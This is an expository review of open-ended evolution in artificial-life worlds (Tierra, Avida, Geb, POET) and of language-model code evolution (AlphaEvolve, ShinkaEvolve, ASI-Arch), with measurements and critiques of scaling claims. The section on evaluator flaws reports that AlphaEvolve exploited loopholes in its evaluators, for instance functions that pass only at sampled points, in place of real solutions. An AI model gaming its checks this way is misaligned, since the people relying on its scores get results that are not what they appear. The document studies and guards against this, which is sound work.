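Ray wrote the first program by hand. Its 80 instructions only found the program's beginning and end, reserved a block of memory of the same length, and copied the program into it. The memory had room for about 60,000 instructions. When it was 80 per cent full, the system began deleting programs, mostly old ones and those that had made many errors. Random copying errors produced variation. Programs that copied themselves quickly or escaped deletion for longer became more common, without any fitness score.

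Parasites typically appeared within the first few million executed instructions. Tierra's programs locate pieces of code by searching for short markers. In the first program, the marker 1100 stood at the start of the copying code and 1110 at the end of the program. A single flipped bit could turn the first marker into the second. The program then calculated its own length as 45 instructions and produced a 45-instruction parasite with no copying code. The parasite could not reproduce alone, but it could use a neighbour's copying code because Tierra lets programs run one another's code, though not overwrite it.

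Programs of 79 instructions evolved resistance to these parasites, and a 51-instruction parasite later got around it. Hyper-parasites evolved next. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying code, that code replaced the parasite's record of its location and size with the hyper-parasite's own, so the parasite's processor time went into copying the hyper-parasite from then on. Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger that he had not expected such variety.

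Evolution also made the programs more efficient. According to Messenger, the smallest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the first program. That kind of progress is limited because a program can only get so short.

Ray also made long runs with no built-in advantage for short or long programs. Programs 80-odd instructions long dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Then, within another one or two million, programs about 400 to 800 instructions long took over. Ray never saw another large change in program size in these populations, but the longest run ended at 2.86 billion executed instructions. The short programs had sometimes dominated for half that long before being replaced, so longer runs might have shown another change.

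### Avida and the value of intermediate steps

Avida also contains self-copying programs, but researchers can reward them with extra processor time for doing calculations. Lenski, who started the bacterial experiment, used Avida with Ofria and other colleagues to study how a complicated ability evolves (*The evolutionary origin of complex features*, 2003).

The ability was a logic function called EQU, which compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. The programs had only one built-in logic instruction, NAND, and EQU requires at least five uses of it, along with instructions that move the data. The shortest version the researchers could write by hand took 19 instructions. They also rewarded eight simpler functions. Performing the simplest doubled a program's speed, while performing EQU multiplied it by 32.

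Each population had 3,600 programs and ran for the equivalent of about 16,000 generations of the ancestor.

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

No single simpler function was necessary for EQU to evolve, but some of them had to be rewarded. In the populations with no intermediate rewards, programs stayed shorter and reproduced faster, so these populations tested about 76 per cent more genotypes (distinct programs) on average, but they still failed to evolve EQU. Useful intermediate steps therefore mattered more for EQU than a moderate increase in search. The experiment can't rule out success without these rewards if the search were, for example, a million times larger.

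The researchers traced every ancestor of one successful program. A single mutation had produced EQU, but the function depended on 35 of the program's 60 instructions, and 22 of those also served simpler functions. The preceding mutation had knocked out NAND and cut fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed it, EQU disappeared, so a search that kept only improvements would have rejected that mutation and not reached EQU by this route.

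The researchers had chosen only nine abilities to reward, so this world could not have kept rewarding new ones. By the end of the run, the most common program in the population they traced had all nine. After that, it could gain only by copying itself more efficiently.

### Measuring adaptation against a shadow population

New programs alone are weak evidence of open-ended evolution, since random mutation produces them endlessly. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, looked for new things that last. Their method attaches a counter to each component of a world, such as a genotype or a family of species, and adds one for every time step that the component exists. If $a_i(t)$ is the counter of component $i$ and $D(t)$ is the number of components present (the diversity), the mean activity is

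$$\bar{A}(t) = \frac{1}{D(t)}\sum_i a_i(t).$$

Three genotypes that have lasted 100, 40 and 10 steps, for example, have a mean activity of 50.

Some components last a long time by luck. To account for this, Bedau and colleagues ran a "shadow" population with the same mutation rate but no selection. Whenever an organism in the original population reproduced or died, a random member of the shadow population did the same. Genotypes in the shadow population could persist only by chance, so any extra persistence in the original population was evidence of adaptation. Another statistic, new activity, measures how many components have just reached the age at which adaptation becomes a likelier explanation than luck.

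Bedau and colleagues applied these measures to Echo, a simulated world created by the computer scientist John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate, and to two fossil databases. The larger covered 7,111 families of organisms.

| Adaptive activity | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Where they found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Bounded | Zero | Zero | All shadows; Echo with extreme mutation rates |
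| Bounded | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo with moderate mutation rates and frequent interactions |
| Unbounded | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record |

Echo never showed unbounded activity, whatever its settings. Bedau and colleagues suspected that no artificial system of the time did, and that all of them "lack some important characteristic" of life on Earth.

The fossil record and the Echo runs are less comparable than the table suggests. The fossil record has no shadow population, so Bedau and colleagues instead assumed that badly adapted families would usually have died out before leaving fossils. Recent rocks also preserve more fossils than old ones, which exaggerates the rise in diversity. The Echo runs took place in a world with a single site, which has far less room for diversity than a planet.

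Their definition of "unbounded" is also stricter than it sounds. A quantity $f(t)$ qualifies only if its highest value, divided by time, stays above zero in the long run, which means it has to grow at least in proportion to time. The fitness of Lenski's bacteria would therefore count as bounded, although the power law fitted to it has no upper limit.

### Geb and the logarithm of world size

The first artificial world to pass the test was Geb, created by the computer scientist Alastair Channon. Its agents move and interact on a square grid, controlled by neural networks that develop from their genes. Geb has no fitness score, and agents have evolved to follow, fight, flee from and mimic one another. In *Passing the ALife test*, Channon (2001) reported the result and then looked for weaknesses in the test. One later improvement regularly reset the shadow to match the real population, so that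 the two could not drift far apart. Geb passed this stricter version too.

Passing the test showed that successful new genes kept appearing, but the agents might not have become more complex. In *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* (2019), Channon measured an agent's complexity as the number of different genes that helped build its neural network. He recorded the highest complexity of any agent in each run and averaged the results over time steps 2 million to 3 million.

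Two settings limit complexity in Geb. One is the length of the world, since a grid of length $w$ holds at most $w^2$ agents. The other is the maximum number of neurons per agent, $m$. Channon tried lengths of 10, 20, 40 and 80 and neuron limits of 20, 40, 80 and 160, with 20 runs for each of the 16 combinations. Some of the runs took years. Raising either limit alone brought complexity up to a ceiling. When he raised both together, complexity kept growing throughout the tested range. Channon's fitted curve simplifies to

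$$\text{complexity} \approx a + b\,\ln\!\left(\frac{wm}{w+m}\right),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. With both settings at 20, the fraction equals 10. Raising only the neuron limit to 160 brings it to 17.8, and no neuron limit, however high, could take it past 20. Raising both settings to 80 brings it to 40.

The ceilings help rule out the explanation that bigger agents merely gathered useless genes, because more neurons alone should then have been enough to avoid them. They also help rule out the idea that bigger populations merely offered more chances to find an unusual agent, since in that case a larger world alone should have been enough.

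"Indefinitely scalable" is a strong phrase for a result that Channon limits to the range tested. The longest series covers only three doublings of both settings, so a curve that levels off at a higher value could fit as well. Growth was logarithmic, with each doubling adding about the same number of genes. Ten more doublings would require a world about a thousand times as long, with room for a million times as many agents. Channon concludes that complexity like nature's will almost certainly need a faster kind of growth.

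### POET

In Tierra and Geb, the organisms challenge one another while the physical setting stays the same. POET, short for Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, changes the setting as well. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, used it to evolve obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged robot, along with the neural networks that control the robot. Each course has its own network, or agent. A run starts with one flat course and an untrained agent, then repeats three steps:

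1. **New courses.** POET alters the stumps, gaps or roughness of courses whose agents already score at least 200. It accepts an altered course only if its starting agent scores between 50 and 300, which excludes hopeless and trivial courses, and it prefers courses unlike earlier ones. Once 20 courses are active, each new one replaces the oldest.
2. **Training.** An evolution strategy improves each agent on its own course, testing 512 perturbed copies per step.
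3. **Transfer.** POET tries copies of each agent on the other courses. A copy that does better than a course's own agent takes its place.

POET can improve an agent by transferring it to another course and back. One agent had learned to cross flat ground almost on its knees. A copy moved to a new course with small stumps kept tripping, but eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then transferred the copy back to the flat course, where it scored 349 after further training. The original agent scored only 309 with the same amount of training and never learned to stand. In three runs without transfer, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest category.

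Each full POET run took about ten days on 256 processor cores, or roughly 61,000 core-hours. To test whether the evolving courses were necessary, Wang and colleagues used the same evolution strategy to train new agents directly on five courses that POET had created and solved. The best score in five attempts at each course ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, and a course counted as solved at 230. The agents usually learned to stop in front of the first difficult obstacle, because falling carried a 100-point penalty.

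A gentler method started on flat ground and gradually made the obstacles more like those of the target course. It often solved courses in the easiest of the three categories, but not in the two harder ones.

These results are good evidence that a varied set of courses can lead to skills that direct training misses. They don't show that POET uses the least compute to solve a particular course. The researchers chose the targets from POET's successes, and POET had been free to follow whichever courses turned out to be solvable. The gradual method also received only as many training steps as POET had used on the target and its direct ancestors. That count leaves out the steps POET used on the other courses in the run, though those steps also produced solutions to many of those courses.

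### Where POET levelled off

POET's progress is hard to measure because it has no final target. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) introduced a count called ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A course is counted if, when it appears, it is neither too easy nor too hard for all the agents produced so far in the run, and if some agent eventually solves it.

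The original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. POET described courses with a short list of numbers, such as stump height and gap width, and was gradually running out of new combinations. *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (2022) also attributes the limited variety of courses to this fixed description.

Enhanced POET describes each course with a small neural network that gives the height of the ground at each horizontal position. Since this network can grow, it can in principle produce any landscape. Enhanced POET also judges a course's novelty by how the agents rank on it. A robot that walks with one leg raised might come last on flat ground and first among high stumps, so adding stumps creates a meaningfully different course. This measure required 82 per cent more training than the earlier hand-made one to reach the same results on the old courses,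 but it works with any kind of landscape. A stricter rule for transfers saved about a fifth of the training.

In five runs, Enhanced POET's count rose almost in a straight line for 60,000 iterations, with a slight slowdown after 30,000. Each run took about 12 days on 750 cores, or about 216,000 core-hours. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses, which need more training. They still expect the count to stop rising eventually, because a two-legged robot can cross only so many kinds of ground.

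A rising count, like Langdon's tally of late improvements, doesn't measure the size of each step. The thousandth course might require a new way of walking or just a small adjustment. Videos and pictures from the runs show varied terrain and several distinct gaits, but every agent is still a walker on an obstacle course.

### Too little compute or a missing ingredient

*Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability* (2020) argues that limited computing resources are at least part of what holds artificial life back, and cites Channon's work on Geb. A computer's memory limits how many different organisms it can hold. On this view, Echo's bounded diversity is partly due to the size of its world. The paper also notes that single processors have almost stopped getting faster, so a larger world has to run on many processors at once.

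Geb only weakly supports this explanation. Its agents became more complex when Channon raised two limits together, so the extra compute helped only because he raised both. At a logarithmic rate, getting anywhere near the complexity of living things through compute alone would also take a very large amount of compute.

The evidence for a missing ingredient is more direct. Avida's programs never evolved EQU without rewards for simpler functions, even though those runs tested more genotypes. The original POET made little progress after 20,000 iterations despite using more compute, while Enhanced POET, a version with richer courses, kept progressing. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) argues that progress in ordinary reinforcement learning also stalls once a game has no new challenges. The POET comparison doesn't isolate the effect of richer courses, because Enhanced POET also changed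 the novelty measure and the transfer rule.

The two explanations are compatible. POET's first plateau came from its design, but once Wang and colleagues had removed that limit, training time became the main one. The plateau of AdA, DeepMind's reinforcement learning agent, also had both kinds of cause. The disagreement is about what would happen in a much larger world of the kind built so far. If each fix to the design only leads to another plateau, more compute will keep running into limits that someone has to find and remove by hand.

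Some researchers hope evolution could remove those limits itself. Channon points to major transitions, such as the one from single cells to multicellular bodies, which give evolution new kinds of entities to work with. *Hash Chemistry* (2026) looks for the simplest models in which complexity grows. It draws on Hiroki Sayama's proposal to let small entities join into larger ones so that the number of possible entities increases enormously.

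### Language and vision models in open-ended worlds

An AI model can also enlarge the space of possible worlds by writing them. In *SimWorld Studio* (2026), an evolving coding agent generates environments in which agents with simulated bodies learn. Code can describe far more than the height of the ground, so this removes the limit that stopped the original POET. *Agent-World* (2026) generates environments and tasks for language-model agents on a large scale. Before the main training, its agents learn from 40,000 recorded attempts by an existing model. The researchers then evaluate the agents on standard benchmarks, which can show whether the environments teach useful skills but not whether a longer run would keep producing new environments.

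Models can also judge what is interesting. On the website Picbreeder, people evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, with no shared target. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaces those people with vision-language models, which process both images and text, and compares the results with the human originals. Some settings reliably produced odd behavior. When many models took part, images spread that seemed to be adversarial, exploiting quirks in how the models process pictures. Exploitable evaluators are a familiar problem, and the problem matters more in a search without a target, where the evaluator's preferences are the only guide. The paper calls for longer and larger runs before drawing conclusions about how open-ended such models can be.

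*TerraLingua* (2026) objects to prompting a model to look for novelty, because the prompt builds in an agenda. Its world contains language-model agents with no preset objectives. It also raises a problem that Bedau and colleagues had acknowledged, which is that researchers have to decide in advance what to count, while an open-ended world may produce novelty they didn't foresee. Language-model agents also start with a great deal of knowledge from human writing, whereas Ray's first program could only copy itself. New behaviour in such a world might therefore come mostly from the models' training rather than the world's history. A shadow population, with the same models but no selection or inheritance, would help to separate the two.

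## Programs evolved with language models

Koza, Langdon and Ray changed programs at random, and most of those changes either broke the program or did nothing. A language model trained on human code can propose changes that run and often make sense. Google DeepMind used this idea to build FunSearch in 2023 and later AlphaEvolve, a more general successor. Other groups have since released open versions, which let outsiders test how results improve with compute.

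### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work

The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks programs from an archive, favouring those with high scores.
2. It puts them in a prompt with a description of the problem and asks a language model for a better version.
3. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
4. If the score is good enough, the program enters the archive and can become a parent.

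According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve keeps its archive varied with MAP-Elites or with islands, which are populations that evolve mostly separately.

FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to 20 lines. It needed millions of samples from a small language model and did not benefit from larger ones. AlphaEvolve rewrites files of several hundred lines in any programming language, benefits from stronger models, and needs only thousands of samples.

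Georgiev and colleagues explain why it can be better to search among programs than among the objects they produce. Suppose a mathematician wants a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no triangles or four-sided loops. An ordinary search adds and removes links one at a time, and can get stuck on an irregular network that no single change improves. The best network is highly regular, so a short program can generate it, while many of the irregular ones have no short program.

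However, one call to a language model takes far more compute than changing one link. AlphaEvolve's "search mode" addresses this by evolving programs that are themselves searches. Each program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and is scored on the quality of what it finds. A single call can therefore lead to millions of trials that each take little compute, and a count of calls doesn't include them.

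### Results and success rates

FunSearch found new solutions to the cap set problem, in which the goal is to choose as many points as possible from a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. Xing and colleagues cite only 4 successes in 140 runs, or about 3 per cent. At that rate, someone would need 24 runs for an even chance of at least one success and more than 100 for a 95 per cent chance.

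*AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind's launch announcement, reports tests of the system on more than 50 open mathematical problems. The system matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of them and improved on it in 20 per cent. These are shares of problems, so they don't show how often a single run succeeds. The system found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen published in 1969. It also found an arrangement of 593 spheres that all touch a central one in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record.

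Georgiev and colleagues later tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, with similar results and some clear failures. They reported that it did best on constructions that known techniques could reach but nobody had spent the time to find.

By 2026 Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to help design its AI chips, and the system had cut unnecessary writes to storage in the Spanner database by 20 per cent, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). It has also helped mathematicians solve some of the problems that Paul Erdős left unsolved. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a limited release to Google Cloud customers in December 2025, and general release followed in July 2026.

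Google Cloud customers' runs of AlphaEvolve are fairly small. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) describe two examples in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*. A retailer cut its forecasting error by more than 5 per cent in 200 iterations, and a payments company doubled the speed of a training pipeline after testing nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. A vendor has little reason to publicise failed runs, so we can't estimate a success rate from these cases.

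Published comparisons between systems are also hard to interpret. Xing and colleagues point out that most developers report the best of an unstated number of runs, and that the length of a run varies from about 150 model calls in ShinkaEvolve, an open system from the company Sakana AI, to 204,800 candidates in another system. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system beat ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve on six of nine problems with equal budgets. When Xing and colleagues ran all three systems with a small model, CodeEvolve came last on every task.

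### Smooth averages and stalled runs

Xing and colleagues set out to measure what a typical run achieves. They used five open language models, four from the Qwen3 family with 1.7 to 14 billion weights and Llama-3.1-8B, on three geometry tasks:

- **Circle packing:** fit 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible.
- **Point spacing:** place 16 points so that the closest pair is as far apart as possible relative to the farthest pair.
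- **Triangles:** place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

A fitness of 1 equals the best published result. In the main experiments, the best program so far was always the only parent, and a child replaced it only by scoring higher. Budgets ran from 8 to 512 calls, or up to 128 for the two smallest models. Xing and colleagues ran each setting ten times with different random seeds. For every budget, they tried several ways of dividing the calls between generations and children per generation, and recorded the highest mean fitness.

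That figure rose smoothly with compute for every model. Larger models did better per call, but each of their calls took more computation. When Xing and colleagues plotted fitness against computation instead of calls, the curves for the models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights nearly coincided on the point-spacing task. Part of the rise may be luck, since there were ten ways of dividing a budget of 512 calls to choose from, but only four for a budget of 8.

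Individual runs improved in jumps rather than along the smooth curve. In one circle-packing run, the model spent 437 generations writing programs that set the circles' positions explicitly, in rows, and fitness got no higher than 0.82. In generation 438 it called a numerical optimiser from SciPy, a standard Python library, and fitness jumped to 0.98. In another run, the model first called an optimiser in generation 13. If each run jumps at a different time, the average of ten runs climbs gradually.

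On the point-spacing task, runs that used numerical optimisers got stuck below the score a simpler program can reach. A short program that puts 5 points on an inner circle and 11 on an outer one scores 0.96, while the six of ten runs that used numerical optimisers finished between 0.58 and 0.95. One of these reached 0.67 in generation 8, and none of its next 504 children did better. A run on the triangle task also got stuck after adopting a program that let points fall outside the triangle, and 465 of its next 466 children scored zero.

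In all these cases, the run settled early on one type of algorithm, which then limited how much it could improve. Small edits could not turn that algorithm into a better type, and a rewrite survived only if it won on its first attempt. More generations do help, as the jump at generation 438 shows, but the wait for an improvement is unpredictable.

Xing and colleagues therefore tried keeping ten runs going and giving more calls to the promising ones. With the 8-billion-weight Qwen model on the triangle task, mean fitness rose from 0.68 for a single run to 0.87 with the same 512 calls. The standard error was 0.17, so the true gain could be much smaller. Across eight combinations of model and task, the method beat the best island-based system by an average of 12.3 per cent. It could not make up for a weak model, and Llama reached only 0.44 on the triangle task.

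### Dividing a budget between depth and breadth

Let $V$ be the normalised fitness, $T$ the number of generations (depth) and $N$ the number of children per generation (breadth). Xing and colleagues summarise their results with the formula

$$\log(1-V) = b_0 + a\log T + b\log N + c\,\log T\,\log N.$$

The left side is the logarithm of the gap between the search's result and the best published one. If $c$ is zero, the gap follows a power law in $T$ and another in $N$. A negative $c$ means depth and breadth reinforce each other, so a mixture can beat either extreme.

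For circle packing with the 8-billion-weight Qwen model, the fitted values are $b_0=-0.020$, $a=-0.602$, $b=-0.496$ and $c=-0.027$, using natural logarithms. With 128 calls, $\log 128 = 4.852$. If all the calls go to depth, $T=128$ and $N=1$. Since $\log 1 = 0$, the last two terms vanish:

$$\log(1-V) = -0.020 - 0.602\times 4.852 = -2.941, \qquad 1-V \approx 0.053.$$

If all the calls go to breadth, which is best-of-N sampling, then $T=1$ and $N=128$:

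$$\log(1-V) = -0.020 - 0.496\times 4.852 = -2.427, \qquad 1-V \approx 0.088.$$

The same calculation for other divisions, and for the point-spacing task with the same model, gives these remaining gaps:

| Generations × children | Circle packing | Point spacing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 128 | 0.088 | 0.136 |
| 8 × 16 | 0.061 | 0.087 |
| 32 × 4 | 0.054 | 0.108 |
| 128 × 1 | 0.053 | 0.202 |

In circle packing, any number of generations from 32 up works about equally well. For point spacing, $c$ is more negative, at −0.106, and the best division is near the middle. The stalled runs suggest that this is because, when the model seldom proposes the right type of algorithm, parallel attempts make it more likely that one of them finds it before the search settles on something worse.

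The formula fits the data only roughly. It predicts an advantage of 0.035 for depth over best-of-N sampling in circle packing, but the measured advantage of the best division at 128 calls was 0.119. It also fails at the edge of the tested range, where it predicts a gap of 0.023 for 512 generations of one child each, but the actual runs averaged 0.003.

The formula also can't show whether the search saturates, because its ceiling is fixed in advance at the best published result, and Xing and colleagues excluded settings with a fitness above 0.97 from the fit. The fit shows that the search approaches a known target at a roughly power-law rate, but it gives no information about progress beyond that target.

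### How much the evolution adds

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) asked whether archives and parent selection are needed. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, they compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine problems from AlphaEvolve's original set. Each method could spend 20 dollars per problem on Gemini 2.5 models.

The first was best-of-N sampling. The second, a sequential baseline, generated programs in batches of 20 and showed the model three programs from the previous batch when asking for each new one. Those three were chosen at random, regardless of score, from the programs that had run without errors, so new programs could inherit from earlier ones but there was almost no selection.

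| Problem (↑ higher is better, ↓ lower is better) | ShinkaEvolve | Best-of-N | Sequential baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality ↓ | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality ↑ | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality ↓ | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap ↓ | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets ↑ | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
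| Point spacing ↓ | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Triangles ↑ | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions ↑ | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing ↑ | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Best-of-N sampling tied ShinkaEvolve on two problems and beat it on two others. The sequential baseline tied it on two and beat it on four. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem because of the cost, and some of these results could easily change in a repeat, given how much identical runs varied in Xing and colleagues' experiments. Still, if the extra parts in ShinkaEvolve's thousands of lines of code mattered much on these problems, it should have won more clearly.

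The two studies seem to disagree about inheritance, but their results on the triangle task, which both used, suggest that evolution adds less when the language model is stronger, because a stronger model can write a good optimiser at the first attempt. With independent samples, the 8-billion-weight Qwen model reached 34 per cent of the record, and inheritance raised that to 67 per cent. Gemini reached 92 per cent with independent samples alone, though from more of them, and the sequential baseline reached the record.

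Prompts can also make one search method look better than another. ShinkaEvolve's standard circle-packing prompt includes expert advice and mentions SciPy's optimiser, which one of the Qwen runs took 438 generations to discover. ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. The expert prompt made both simple methods slightly worse, so advice tuned to one system may not help another.

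### Where the ceiling lies

All three methods reached 0.3521 on the uncertainty inequality. This problem concerns how tightly a function and its Fourier transform, which breaks the function down into frequencies, can both be confined. A smaller number is a better bound. AlphaEvolve had also reached 0.3521, slightly better than the earlier bound of 0.3523.

The tie came from how people had set up the problem. Every candidate was a sum of four standard building blocks, so the search only had to choose a few coefficients. Once a method found the best coefficients, more compute could not improve the result. Gideoni and colleagues extended the sum to eight building blocks and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. All three methods then reached 0.3482 for the same 20 dollars. The new formulation improved the bound by 0.0039, about 20 times as much as AlphaEvolve's search had gained within the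 old one.

Restricting the search space can also lower the best result a search can reach. When the researchers limited the circles to a radius of 0.1, slightly smaller than the largest ones in good packings, all three methods stopped at 2.514. In these cases the search space set the limit, and neither a larger budget nor a better search method would have raised it.

Even a hint can change what a search finds. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small Nikodym sets in a grid of $q^2$ points. Without a hint, it found sets that left out a number of points roughly proportional to $q\log q$. They then told it that a set could leave out about $q^{3/2}$ points, which is far more when $q$ is large, and it eventually found several such sets. The search space had not changed, so the original limit must have come from which programs the language model proposed.

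The search method matters on some tasks, as AdaEvolve's lead on the server-scheduling problem showed. AlphaEvolve also reached 593 touching spheres, far more than the 402 to 438 reached in the $20 test, though Gideoni and colleagues suspect it had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge. But if several unrelated methods stop at the same number, the more likely cause is how the problem was formulated, and so far people have usually been the ones to change the formulation.

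### Noisy scores select poor agents

Gideoni and colleagues studied searches for agent scaffolds, programs that make a series of language-model calls to solve a problem. Unlike a mathematical construction, a scaffold can get a different score each time it is tested, because it may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Each scaffold's score came from three attempts at each of 30 questions from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest.

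The winning scaffolds from all the searches lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the researchers tested them on the 2025 contest. Those questions may have been harder, but a hand-written scaffold that asked the model the same question several times and took the most common answer lost only about 5 points. It also beat every evolved scaffold on the new questions. When the researchers scored the evolved scaffolds ten times on the original questions, their accuracy was lower than the searches had recorded.

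Selection causes this drop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 scaffolds all have a true accuracy of 40 per cent and each measurement is off by about 4 points in either direction. The highest of the 50 scores will be about 49 per cent on average, so the search will appear to have improved accuracy by 9 points when it hasn't. Testing more scaffolds would make the false improvement larger.

Reducing the measurement error on the 2025 contest to half a point would take more than 60 attempts at each question. Gideoni and colleagues suggest giving every scaffold a short test and only the top fifth a longer one, which requires about half as much testing as giving them all the longer test. With this procedure and a stricter way of comparing the finalists, best-of-N sampling found a scaffold about as good as a majority vote over ten answers.

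### The claim of a linear law of discovery

In July 2025 Yixiu Liu and colleagues made a much stronger claim about scaling. In the abstract of *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, they announced "the first empirical scaling law for scientific discovery itself". Their system, ASI-Arch, uses language models to propose, program and test new designs for neural networks. Their evidence was that the cumulative number of record-setting designs rose almost linearly with the number of experiments.

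The current version is more restrained. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, no longer mention a scaling law in the abstract, but still conclude that more compute reliably leads to more discoveries. They searched for new forms of linear attention, a cheaper version of the mechanism that language models use to relate the words in a text. The count came from three stages:

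1. ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments on tiny networks with 20 million weights.
2. Of these designs, 1,350 beat a baseline called DeltaNet and passed the other checks.
3. The researchers picked about 150 of them to train with 340 million weights, and 105 beat the existing designs they used for comparison.

The rate was about one discovery per 17 experiments. The designs to beat stayed the same throughout, so a straight line means only that the success rate was steady. Best-of-N sampling from a source that never improves would also produce a straight line.

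A count of designs that beat every earlier one would grow differently. In 1,773 independent draws from an unchanging source, the expected count is about $\ln 1773 + 0.58 \approx 8$, and each tenfold increase in draws adds only 2.3 more. The line also depends on which 150 designs the researchers chose to test, since about 1,200 others had passed the same checks.

The gains were modest. At 340 million weights, the 105 designs beat the baseline, Gated DeltaNet, by 0.27 to 2.48 points on a set of standard benchmarks. Xu and colleagues then trained the best five with 1.3 billion weights. The top one averaged 52.0 per cent, compared with 51.0 for DeltaNet and 51.4 for Mamba2, a leading human design, and one of the five did worse than Mamba2. Small differences may also not hold at a larger scale. Gated DeltaNet was 0.9 points ahead of DeltaNet at 340 million weights but 0.6 points behind at 1.3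 billion, on a somewhat different set of tests.

Some evidence suggests that ASI-Arch's search improved as it went. The average error of its top 50 designs kept falling, although the top 50 of a growing collection would improve even under random sampling. When ASI-Arch and OpenEvolve were given 120 attempts each, ASI-Arch reduced the error on tiny networks by 6.4 per cent and OpenEvolve by 0.9 per cent. A run without inheritance, using the same models and prompts, would test how much the accumulated results contributed.

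The experiments covered one component of one kind of network, over fewer than two thousand trials. In one later rerun, the best score did not change between the 20th result and the 100th, then rose by 7 per cent before the 120th. A count of discoveries does not show pauses like this, because it includes designs that beat the fixed baseline but not the current best.

### Evaluator flaws in mathematical search

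Evolutionary search can exploit its score even in mathematics, where the rules are exact, because the evaluator is a program that checks a simplified version of those rules. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the evaluator instead of real solutions.

Some loopholes arose because evaluators checked a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function $\cos(20\pi x)$ equals 1 at each of those points and −1 halfway between them, so it passes. If dips below zero between the test points raise the score, the search will tend to find functions like this. A finer grid makes the gaps smaller but doesn't remove them.

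Other loopholes arose because cheap language models gave unreliable answers. The search also sometimes drifted towards trivial solutions that satisfied the evaluator but had no mathematical interest.

Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in grids based on prime numbers. The evaluator could try only a limited number of primes, so even a construction with a high score needed a proof that it worked for the rest. For one construction in three dimensions, an AI system called Deep Think wrote a general proof, and another, AlphaProof, turned it into a form that a computer could check. The proofs in four and five dimensions were too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked them by hand.

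Proof isn't available for most engineering problems, so developers have to rely on specific safeguards. ASI-Arch discards any network whose error is more than 10 per cent below the baseline's, assuming it has seen the answers. This rule would also discard a real breakthrough of that size. ASI-Arch also checks that changing later words in a text doesn't affect how the network processes earlier ones.

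Georgiev and colleagues needed at most a few hours, on average, to set up a problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, describes many months of effort to find the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led to valid solutions. Both can be true, because an expert can write a first evaluator in a few hours but may not learn what it fails to check until the search starts returning programs.

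## Simulated agents whose goals were themselves evolved

A program can exploit a loophole in its evaluator without pursuing a goal. To study where goals come from, some researchers have built agents that learn from their own judgments of good and bad, and have let evolution or another search determine those judgments. David Ackley and Michael Littman described an early example in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1991).

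### Two inherited networks

Ackley and Littman's agents live on a grid with plants to eat, walls that injure them, carnivores that hunt them and trees where they can hide. They die when they run out of energy or health, and reproduce when they have stored enough energy, without any explicit fitness score.

Each agent inherits two small neural networks. The action network chooses moves, and its weights change as the agent learns. The evaluation network turns the same sensory input into a number for how good the situation is, and its weights stay fixed for life. After each move, the agent compares its new judgement with the previous one:

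$$r_t = E(x_t) - E(x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is what the agent senses at time $t$ and $E$ is its evaluation network. If $r_t$ is positive, the agent becomes more likely to repeat the move in similar situations. If it is negative, the agent becomes less likely to. Ackley and Littman designed the world, the senses and this learning rule, but left the content of the judgements to mutation and selection.

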